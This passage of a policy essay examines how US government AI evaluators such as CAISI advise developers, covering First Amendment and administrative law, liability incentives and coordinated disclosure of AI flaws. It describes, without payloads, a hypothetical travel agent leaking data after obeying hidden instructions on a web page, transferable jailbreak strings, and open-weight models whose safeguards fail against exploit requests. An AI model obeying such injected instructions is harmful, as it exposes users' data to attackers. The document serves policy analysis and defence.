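CAISI played a small part. Its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that these tests influenced the decision. CAISI later tested Fable's old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", even though the company had just lost its two newest models over its safeguards. CAISI could not give its own account. The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported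 that White House officials had told it to stop publishing assessments while they carried out the executive order.

The public record does not show whether CAISI recommended the new classifier, whether CAISI's approval was a condition of lifting the controls, or whether officials ever gave Anthropic a written test to pass. It also does not show why officials who had asked for a guarantee settled for 99%.

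The case supports the objection in that Anthropic refused a request and lost both models within hours. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the order had "no due process for the affected company", and considers this a serious problem even if the danger was real. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute and through a fair process based on technical facts.

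A report-only rule for CAISI would have prevented none of this, because CAISI neither found the jailbreak nor made the demands. But a clear recommendation might have helped. If officials had written on 12 June that Anthropic should block the reported technique in 99% of attempts, its engineers would have had a target from the first day. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for security problems in AI models; specific advice from a technical body would be one such remedy.

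### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a similar request two weeks after the shutdown. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly, but on 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

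No known order required OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic, and that the export controls therefore worked as an implicit threat to every other developer. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the timing. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", and described its decision as the best way to work with the administration towards wider access. It isn't clear whether any test result prompted the request, or whether an official mentioned consequences.

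The request was also about who could use the model, not how to repair it. Outsiders can't easily check that kind of advice because there is no fix to retest. The limit ended when the administration was satisfied, but its reasons are still not public.

### A review framework that outsiders cannot read

A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On 4 August, officials told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish it. Other firms might decline to take part because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

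In September, the standards that companies had to meet were still unknown. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) thought the pages revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reports that the administration declined in early November to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know, among other things, which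 models the framework covers or who has access to it.

Officials could publish the procedure and keep the test questions secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass. The published procedure could state who makes recommendations, whether a developer may refuse them, and what happens if it does. Without that information, a developer outside the small group that officials briefed cannot tell whether a recommendation is optional or a condition of release.

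### How courts distinguish advice from coercion

The First Amendment limits how hard officials may press a private company to suppress speech. In the leading case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. But its notices mentioned its power to recommend prosecutions, it sent the lists to the police, and an officer visited the distributor to ask how it had responded. The distributor stopped selling the listed publications, and the Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional.

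The Court added that officials may consult privately with a company when they genuinely want to help it comply with the law. Most technical advice from an AI evaluator would be much more like this kind of consultation than like a police visit.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) updated the test. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's violations if the insurer stopped covering gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. It asked whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government punishment meant to suppress speech. Courts often consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

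*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes it hard for anyone other than the company to sue. Federal officials had urged social media platforms to act against false claims about COVID-19 and elections. Two states and several users sued, but the Court held that they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms. A customer who lost a feature after CAISI gave advice would face the same difficulty, because the developer might have removed the feature anyway. OpenAI publicly attributed the limit on GPT-5.6 to the government, which is unusual, but the limit lasted less than two weeks, so a customer would have struggled to get a court order before it ended.

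These cases protect speech, and much AI security advice may not involve speech. A court would probably see a confirmation step in an AI travel agent as an ordinary security feature. Advice that a model should refuse certain questions raises the speech issue more directly. The law is unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are speech.

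### When a court can review advice

A company that cannot show a threat to speech may still be able to challenge advice under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review an agency's final decisions. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a decision is final if the agency has finished deciding and the decision either determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences.

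In *Bennett*, the Fish and Wildlife Service gave another federal agency an opinion on how an irrigation project would affect two endangered species of fish, and recommended minimum water levels. The opinion was advice that the other agency could formally reject, but the agency was protected from penalties for harming the fish only if it followed the opinion's conditions. The Supreme Court held that the opinion was final, so ranchers and irrigation districts could challenge it.

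An AI evaluator's recommendation could become reviewable in the same way. If Congress protected developers from liability or export controls whenever they adopted CAISI's remedies, a recommendation would have legal consequences even though developers could refuse it.

In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied *Bennett* to another dispute between Anthropic and the government. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced in an online post that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. The government argued that the post should not count because Hegseth lacked the power to issue such an order. The judge rejected that argument in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The post took effect immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly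 declining to hire contractors who disobeyed. Officials therefore can't avoid review just by acting informally, though Hegseth's post, unlike a recommendation, read like a command.

Export controls are the most powerful sanction behind CAISI's advice and one of the hardest to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions for public comment and judicial review. A company could still argue in court that Commerce had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it could not bring the ordinary claim that the decision was unreasonable.

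### Three versions of one recommendation

Suppose an evaluator has found the hotel-page leak and wants the company to add a confirmation step. It could give the same advice in three ways:

1. An evaluator with no ties to a regulator writes privately: "You could have the agent ask before it sends data to a new address. The decision is yours."
2. The same evaluator writes: "Have the agent ask before it sends data to a new address, and confirm by 15 January that you have done so."
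3. CAISI sends the first message, word for word. Its parent department can restrict the model.

The private message is advice because it contains no threat, the sender has no power over the company, and nothing happens if the company refuses. A court would find no coercion under *Bantam Books* or *Vullo* and no reviewable decision under *Bennett*.

With the deadline, whether the message is an order depends on what would happen on 16 January. If nothing would happen, it is still advice, though badly worded. If the evaluator would publish the finding, the company is under real pressure, but bad publicity is not usually a legal penalty. The wording still matters because the court in the Pentagon case relied partly on an earlier decision about orders that did not present compliance as optional. The second message doesn't either, so adding a sentence about penalties could make it an order.

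CAISI's message is the hardest to classify. CAISI's inability to restrict a model doesn't by itself make the message advice, since the Rhode Island commission couldn't prosecute a bookseller either. But the commission sent its lists to the police and mentioned prosecution. If a powerful parent department were enough to make advice coercive, much ordinary federal advice would be unlawful. A court would probably treat CAISI's message as advice unless someone suggested, even by a hint, that refusal could lead to a restriction.

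But a developer that remembers June 2026 may be frightened enough to treat CAISI's advice as an order without any hint that it must, even if the advice meets none of the legal tests. To challenge the advice, the company would also have to sue the department that might restrict its next model, and few companies would do that over a confirmation step.

### Ways to keep advice optional

The easiest precaution is to state in writing that a recommendation is not binding. This would help an engineer who has to explain a refusal to the company's lawyers. But courts look at what an agency does as well as what it writes. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court treated guidance as binding despite its disclaimer, because the agency applied it as though it were. A disclaimer also doesn't prevent an agency from using a different law, as Commerce did in the case of Executive Order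 14409, leaving the disclaimer intact.

A stronger version would bind the whole Commerce Department. Congress could bar the department from restricting a model because its developer refused a recommendation, but still let it act on the underlying danger. If the travel company fixed the leak with a list of permitted addresses, the department would have no grounds to act. If the company left a dangerous leak open, the department could use whatever powers it had, but would have to cite the leak as its reason. The American AI Security Act would do the opposite and make the recommendations explicitly binding.

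A right to reply would help correct factual mistakes. In the Pentagon case, the court held that before officials label a company a security risk, they must notify it, disclose the unclassified material they rely on and let it respond at least in writing, unless they show a particular need for urgency. The ruling does not settle what Commerce owes a company before imposing export controls, and optional advice requires no hearing. But even two days to reply could have helped in June, because the main dispute was whether other public models could find the same flaws, which both sides could test.

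The drawback is delay, and officials should not wait two days for a letter if a jailbreak is already helping someone attack a power grid. They could restrict access first and hear the company's side immediately afterwards, provided they explain the emergency in writing.

Separating advisers from enforcement officials would make developers more willing to speak openly. CAISI could withhold its recommendations, and a developer's reasons for refusing them, from the Commerce officials who handle export controls. OSHA's safety consultants already work roughly this way. CAISI's rule, like OSHA's, would need an exception for severe dangers that a developer doesn't fix.

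Separation would not have prevented the June shutdown, because Amazon's warning reached the Treasury Secretary without going through CAISI. Too much separation could also make such decisions worse. CAISI had people who could check whether the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed, but they had too little influence. Enforcement officials should therefore get CAISI's test results, including evidence that a reported weakness is minor, but not a list of companies that turned down its advice.

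## How each rule changes what developers do

A developer decides whether to submit its model for voluntary government testing and whether to fix what the evaluator finds. Recommendations affect both decisions. They can make a fix cheaper, which is a reason to take part. But a written recommendation that the developer turned down could later be cited in a lawsuit, which is a reason not to take part even if the government doesn't threaten to restrict the model.

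### An invented example

The figures here are invented. The travel agent's leak has a 10% chance of causing an incident that would cost the company $40 million in compensation, legal fees and lost business, so the expected cost is $4 million. A fix would remove the whole risk, and the company considers only its own finances.

If the evaluator only reports the leak, the company's engineers have to find the cause before they can repair it. Diagnosis and repair together cost $5 million, so the company doesn't fix it. If the evaluator also recommends a confirmation step, the engineers can skip most of the diagnosis and the cost falls to $3 million. The company then fixes the leak and is $1 million better off.

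Suppose that refusing a written recommendation raises the possible loss to $70 million, because a jury would be harsher on a company that ignored official advice. The expected loss after a refusal is then $7 million, so a $5 million fix becomes worthwhile. But a company that expects the evaluator to recommend a $9 million fix would do better to avoid the test. If it took part, it would refuse the fix and face an expected loss of $7 million, compared with $4 million if it stayed away.

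The table shows the company's expected cost for three possible recommendations.

| Cost of recommended fix | No test | Tested, refusal adds no liability | Tested, refusal adds liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $4 million | $3 million (fixes) | $3 million (fixes) |
| $5 million | $4 million | $4 million (refuses) | $5 million (fixes) |
| $9 million | $4 million | $4 million (refuses) | $7 million (refuses) |
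| Average | $4 million | About $3.7 million | $5 million |

A company that thinks the three possibilities equally likely would avoid the test if refusing a recommendation added liability, unless testing brought it at least $1 million in other benefits. If a law kept refused recommendations out of court, the company would take the test but make only the $3 million fix. Without that protection, the threat of liability would lead a tested company to make the $5 million fix too. Legal protection therefore produces more fixes if developers would otherwise avoid the test, and fewer if they would have taken it anyway.

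Developers have kept taking part in testing so far. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it had two lawsuits pending against the government, and OpenAI submitted Astra after the dispute over GPT-5.6. They evidently get something from testing that the example leaves out, such as expert help, good publicity or a better chance of avoiding compulsory rules. But none of them is known to have been sued over advice it refused, so their behaviour is little evidence of how they would respond to the larger loss.

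Delays also cost developers money. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Trump postponed the June executive order for two weeks over concerns that it could stifle innovation. If the order's 30-day review delayed a product by ten days, and the product would have earned $200,000 a day, the developer would lose $2 million, as much as the recommendation saves in the example.

### What a refused recommendation proves

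A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care. Under Judge Learned Hand's test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. The calculation includes harm to everyone, not only the part the company expects to pay for. If an incident has a 10% chance of happening and would do $80 million of harm in total, the expected harm is $8 million. Skipping a $5 million fix would be negligent, but skipping a $9 million one would not be, even if the evaluator had recommended it.

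A finding gives a company what lawyers call "notice", or knowledge of a danger, even without a recommendation. Once CAISI has told the company that its agent leaked data in 14 of 50 trials, the company can't claim it didn't know, and an injured customer can use the figure to argue that harm was likely. Much of the added liability may therefore come from the finding rather than the recommendation. If the finding alone raised the possible loss to $60 million, the company would spend $5 million on diagnosis and repair without any advice, and a report-only rule would do little to reduce its fear of testing.

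A recommendation adds evidence about precautions, because it names one and suggests that experts thought it practical. Many American states require someone who sues over a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and a refused recommendation would be strong evidence that one did. Courts have not settled when AI software counts as a product. A federal rule of evidence generally prevents plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, but it does not cover advice that a developer refused beforehand.

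The written record can also help the company if it shows a good reason for refusing a fix. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly wrote that the reporting requirements in the draft Great American AI Act would let regulators distinguish negligence from unforeseeable accidents.

The best evidence that companies fear written advice comes from how they respond to cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. It found that lawyers for hacked companies often told investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. The lawyers did this mainly to keep damaging documents away from people who might sue.

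One court ruling helps explain their caution. The law firm Clark Hill tried to withhold a report about a breach of its systems. According to Law360's *Privilege Lessons From Clark Hill Cybersecurity Doc Ruling*, the court noted that the report contained findings and recommended repairs. It concluded that the firm would have needed such a document for ordinary business reasons anyway, which counted against keeping it confidential.

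These interviews show what lawyers do, but they don't measure how much a recommendation adds to a jury's award. Schwarcz and colleagues also mention a more cynical explanation, that emphasizing confidentiality helps lawyers stay in charge of the response. But an AI developer may have even more reason to worry, because its lawyers can't hire CAISI as their own consultant and would struggle to claim that CAISI's advice was privileged. They might ask for the advice by telephone instead of in writing.

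A report-only rule would legally require the same silence that these lawyers impose on investigators. Schwarcz and colleagues argue that this silence makes it harder for companies to learn from attacks and fix long-term problems. That is a good reason to address the liability directly instead of forbidding the advice.

### When staying away is also risky

The company in the example avoids the test partly because an untested company faces only a $40 million loss. If avoiding tests made it look careless, the loss would rise. Above $50 million, the company would take the test even with the added liability for refusal, because its average cost without testing would exceed the $5 million average cost with testing.

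This could happen if outside testing became normal practice. The Cato Institute suggested that courts might eventually treat the White House accord, which promises outside auditors, as an industry standard that binds even companies that never signed it.

Congress could also increase liability for everyone. In October, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If such a law doubled both losses in the example, the company would expect to lose $8 million without a test and about $5.7 million with one, so it would take part and make all three fixes. But it might also decide not to sell the agent, and the $9 million fix would prevent only $8 million of expected harm.

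### Who pays for bad advice

Following official advice would help a developer in court but would not usually be a complete defence. American courts generally treat compliance with even a binding safety regulation as evidence of care, not proof of it, because regulations often set only a minimum standard. They would have less reason to defer to a recommendation the developer could have refused. The Cato Institute points out that the White House accord does not specify whether a favourable audit protects a company from government legal action.

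If the company added CAISI's confirmation step and customers lost money because of a flaw in it that CAISI had overlooked, they would sue the company, which would want the government to pay part of the damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it has a "discretionary function" exception for decisions that involve judgement and are based on public policy.

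The leading case on informal advice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). Without taking formal action, federal regulators had recommended new directors and a consultant to a Texas savings and loan association and advised it on whether its subsidiaries should go into bankruptcy. The association soon announced that it owed far more than it owned, and its former chairman sued for $100 million. The Court held that the exception covered the regulators' advice, however forceful, including advice on day-to-day management.

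The government would probably win a case about AI advice too, but *Gaubert* doesn't guarantee it. The advice in *Gaubert* served policy goals such as protecting the deposit insurance fund, while a recommendation to add a confirmation step may be purely technical. In *Whisnant v. United States* (2005), the federal appeals court that covers California said that scientific and professional judgements about safety rarely count as policy. A separate exception for misrepresentation could still block a company's claim. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a home buyer who had relied on a careless government appraisal lost because of that exception.

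The discretionary function exception does not protect employees who break a mandatory rule, because they had no choice to make. If the law imposed a report-only rule and one of CAISI's staff recommended a fix anyway, the government could not use this exception to defend the advice. A rule that required staff to retest every fix they proposed would create the same risk whenever they skipped the retest.

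The draft Great American AI Act would also have protected its licensed private auditors. According to the Cato Institute, they could have been sued over an audited company's model only for wilful misconduct. The developer would therefore pay for the fix and for most of the adviser's mistakes, whether the adviser is public or private. An adviser that pays for neither has less reason to avoid expensive recommendations, and the prospect of a $9 million recommendation drives away the company in the example.

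### The bar on regulatory use in H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would address one part of this problem. The committee substitute would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information that a developer shared with the center to regulate the developer's activities related to that information. The bill would also exempt the information from freedom-of-information requests.

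If the travel company gave CAISI its internal logs, a state privacy regulator could not use them to order a change to the agent. This bar applies less clearly to the leak, which CAISI's own testers would have discovered using an agent the company supplied. The company could argue that the finding came from information it had shared, and the regulator could reply that the bill protects only what the company handed over. A recommendation is even further removed from the company's own information, because the evaluator wrote it.

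The ban conflicts with another part of the administration's policy. Tom's Hardware notes that President Trump's AI Action Plan instructs regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. Regulators could still use a finding this way if a court read the ban narrowly.

The word "regulate" is also ambiguous. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about digital threats, has a similar bar that expressly includes "an enforcement action". H.R. 9363 omits those words, so an agency might argue that suing a company for past deception is not regulating it. H.R. 9363 is stricter in another respect, because it lacks the 2015 law's exception that lets agencies use shared information to inform cybersecurity rules.

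The House bill does not mention private lawsuits. An injured customer could ask a court to make the company produce its copy of the finding or recommendation, and the exemption from freedom-of-information requests would not prevent that. If the $70 million loss in the example came from a jury verdict, the bar would not reduce it.

Congress could also copy another clause of the 2015 law. Under that clause, the law does not create any duty "to warn or act" because someone received information about a threat, according to the U.S. Code. A similar clause would stop a plaintiff from arguing that CAISI's advice automatically obliged the company to act, but the plaintiff could still use the advice to show what the company knew.

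### Wider legal protection

Companies have also pressed for protection when they share software vulnerabilities. FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, warned that companies would hesitate to give information to Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, if doing so created liability. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) made a similar point about the 2015 law's protections, which were then due to lapse on 30 September. By November, the expiry date had moved to December, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

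The same task force discussed letting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, report vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report, describes a proposal that also covers AI companies. Officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. A month earlier, the task force had warned AI developers of unspecified consequences if they did not report and deal with security incidents.

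A promise from agencies would not stop customers from suing, and it might expire before they sued, because a lawsuit over a leak can easily begin more than a year after the company turned down the advice.

Protection could instead depend on what the developer does. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes a safe harbour for AI developers that adopt recognised security and red-teaming standards. His proposal is based on the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits lawsuits over approved anti-terrorism products. In the example, Congress could protect a company only if it fixed the leak. This would preserve the incentive to make a $5 million fix, but a company that expected evaluators to recommend a $9 million fix would still avoid them. Accepting any adequate fix would help, because a list of permitted addresses might stop the leak for much less.

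For cyberattacks, Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a compromise that would give more confidentiality to material produced during a company's response but require disclosure of specific technical evidence. For AI testing, Congress could keep recommendations out of court but let injured people use the findings. A customer could still prove that the company knew about the leak, and the company's lawyers would have less reason to refuse written advice. This is probably the best balance for ordinary vulnerabilities, because a company already faces considerable pressure to fix them once it receives the finding.

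### Fixing only what the evaluator named

A developer that wants to satisfy an evaluator with little effort may fix only the weakness in the report. No one has published a measurement of how often AI developers do this, but car makers are a good comparison. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began a crash test that struck the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016, the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the top rating.

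The institute had published a test without telling manufacturers how to build cars. A report-only rule therefore would not prevent narrow fixes. A recommendation that named one small patch could make the problem worse, because the company could make that change and claim to have done what the government asked. But a recommendation could help if it explained that the same weakness probably affected emails and calendar invitations as well as web pages.

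The results of AI tests also may not carry over to other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, made this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An agent might stop leaking data from the evaluator's hotel page but still leak it from an airline's page.

Checking only the outcome can also hide an incomplete repair. Sayash Kapoor, who researches AI agents, told the Associated Press that flight-booking tests used to check only whether the agent had booked the right flight, which could miss a serious mistake along the way. Similarly, a filter on outgoing messages could stop the leak while the agent kept obeying the hidden instructions. The next attacker might then tell the agent to cancel a booking, which the filter would not catch.

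### Free diagnosis and large firms

Free advice could also lead developers to do less testing of their own, since a company has less reason to spend $2 million diagnosing a weakness if the government will do it for nothing. There is little evidence that this has happened, and CAISI could not afford to replace that testing for long. If each diagnosis cost the center the same $2 million that it saves the company in the example, five diagnoses would use up its $10 million annual budget.

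Developers would also take a serious risk by waiting, because an evaluator will miss some weaknesses and the developer remains responsible for them. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force, said the industry must vet its products before release, and pointed to existing product-liability law as one way to hold developers accountable (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). An evaluator could discourage developers from relying on it by asking to see their own tests first and diagnosing only the problems they had made a real effort to understand.

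The worry about large firms is more convincing. CAISI's known agreements are with five of the largest developers, so its staff learn mostly from their products. If its advice to them became the accepted standard of care, a small company might have to copy safeguards designed for a much bigger business. A $3 million fix is trivial for Google but would take 15% of a year's revenue at a company with $20 million in annual sales.

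The Cato Institute complains that the White House accord gives smaller companies no say in rules that may eventually govern them. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, the secret framework for reviewing models adds to their disadvantage because only participating companies see its details.

The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) warns that state-managed review gives companies a chance to capture the regulator, and favours decentralised disclosure under widely accepted norms. Large firms could also influence a report-only evaluator by affecting which weaknesses it looks for. Small firms lose more under a report-only rule because they have the most to gain from advice. CAISI could reduce the bias towards large firms by offering small ones agreements too, and by recommending results that they could achieve by cheaper means.

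### Arguments about voluntary testing

The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that OpenAI values the testing or prefers it to the alternatives. Critics object that developers have too much control over the testing. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that companies should not help design their own review. AI companies can also limit private evaluators' access or stop using them, the Associated Press notes, and NPR describes the balance of power as lopsided.

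Private testing may also make government advice less important. On 3 December, the White House said that the companies in its accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press article what role this left for government testing. Government testing could still matter because an auditor hired by one company may not be free to warn its competitors about a weakness they share.

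The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill from August, would let evaluators ask participating developers for internal figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI, MeriTalk reports. Participation in testing would remain voluntary. The figures could help evaluators judge a model, but each extra request for sensitive information gives a developer another reason to decline.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. The company in the example could no longer avoid a $9 million recommendation by withholding its model, and the threat of liability would push it to make the $5 million fix. But the evaluator's advice might get worse. A company forced to hand over its model can still have its lawyers answer every question, and it would be hard to compel the daily conversations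 that helped government testers understand Anthropic's classifiers.

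## Disclosure to other developers, users and the public

An evaluator's finding is rarely useful only to the developer. Other developers may have the same weakness, and users may want to protect themselves before a fix arrives. But publishing the finding also informs attackers. Software security researchers have long handled this conflict through coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell whoever can fix the flaw and publish only after it is fixed or an agreed time has passed.

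### How coordinated disclosure works in ordinary software

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the booking software that many hotels use. The process usually goes like this:

1. The finder privately reports the flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and works out which versions have it.
3. If the vendor doesn't answer, or several vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator can step in. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which the US government helps to fund.
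4. The vendor develops and tests a fix.
5. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory, a public notice that lists the vulnerable versions, the severity and what users should do.
6. If a deadline passes without a fix, the finder or coordinator may publish anyway.

Two international standards describe the vendor's role in handling vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's dealings with outsiders, including how it receives reports and what it puts in an advisory. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing a fix and watching for problems afterwards.

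Neither standard gives vendors a set number of days to fix a flaw, so finders and coordinators set their own deadlines. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, gives vendors 90 days. If they meet the deadline, it usually waits another 30 days so users can install the patch. It allows only seven days when attackers are already using the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days.

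Security advisories normally recommend remedies. If no patch exists, an advisory may offer a workaround, such as switching off the vulnerable feature. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists mitigations in its advisories on industrial equipment. Many come from the vendor, but CISA adds its own. The US government therefore already recommends remedies for private companies' products, and a rule that AI evaluators may only report vulnerabilities would leave them more restricted than CISA.

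### Does the threat of publication speed up patches?

In *An empirical analysis of software vendors' patch release behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. They used records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a security website. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day would have a 36% chance of doing so within 45 days. If the daily chance rose to 2.5%, the 45-day chance would rise to 68%.

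That study measured the effect of publication itself. The evidence on deadlines is weaker because it has no comparison group. *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022) reported that vendors fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Google's Project Zero had sent them under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. Vendors were probably getting better at patching for other reasons too, and some may have given Google's reports priority.

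Publication can also help attackers. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so even a patch released without explanation can reveal the flaw.

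A government AI evaluator would find it harder than Project Zero to set a disclosure deadline. Anyone can buy or download most software, test it and publish the results without the vendor's permission. CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and a developer that disliked the threat of publication could refuse access to its next model. The agreements are not public, so it isn't clear whether CAISI may publish over a developer's objection.

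### Where AI models differ from software

A software vendor can announce that version 4.2 has a flaw and version 4.3 doesn't, but an AI developer's fix usually lowers an attack's success rate without bringing it to zero. An honest advisory would therefore give the success rate before and after the fix, perhaps 28% and 3%, and the number of trials. It would also need the date and settings of the test, because a developer can change a model on its own servers without changing the model's name.

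Most people use the leading models through the developers' servers, so a developer can fix its model for all of those users at once. This removes one of the main reasons for a software advisory, which is to get users to install the patch. Fixing a flaw without announcing it is also safer, because attackers can't take apart a filter on someone else's server as they can a downloaded program. Publishing the flaw still helps customers choose between products and helps other developers who may have the same weakness.

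Those shared weaknesses can be serious. In 2023, Zou and colleagues created strings of text that broke the safeguards of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of the strings also worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect. But the success rate ranged from about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2 to about 87% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A developer that hears about an attack on a competitor therefore still has to test its own model.

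Many other companies may also need to know about the leak. The travel company and 200 others could have built their agents on the same model from a larger developer. The developer could retrain the model for all of them, but each company controls whether its own agent requires approval before sending data. If the evaluator is only allowed to report the leak, all 200 have to work out a remedy themselves or wait for the developer to suggest one.

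Even identifying the vulnerable product can be difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude, which comes in several model families, versions and modes, and which people can also use inside other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the version and the access route to fix a flaw, but most reporting forms have a standard field only for the model's name.

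### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Someone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old version. They can also strip out the safeguards, as Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* points out.

CAISI and the UK institute tested such a model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026 and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks. In the 32-step simulated attack that GPT-5.5 was able to complete, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models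 averaged 28.5 steps, but the evaluators had switched off those models' safeguards.

Waiting 90 days for Moonshot to strengthen Kimi's refusals would have protected almost nobody, because attackers would have kept using the version they had. Owners of badly defended networks were the ones who could use the warning. The best remedies for this kind of weakness are often steps that potential victims can take, and the developer can do little to help.

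Coordinated disclosure makes more sense when the weakness harms the people who run the model. If an open-weight model obeys instructions hidden in web pages, companies that use it will want a better version and will install it. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions of this kind. A company already using DeepSeek could learn from that figure that it had a problem. With advice to add a confirmation step, it would also have known what to do while it waited for a new version or switched to another model.

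### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source system for reporting flaws in AI products. Longpre and colleagues built it because people who find flaws often don't know where to report them, and companies that receive reports rarely pass them on. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intends harm.

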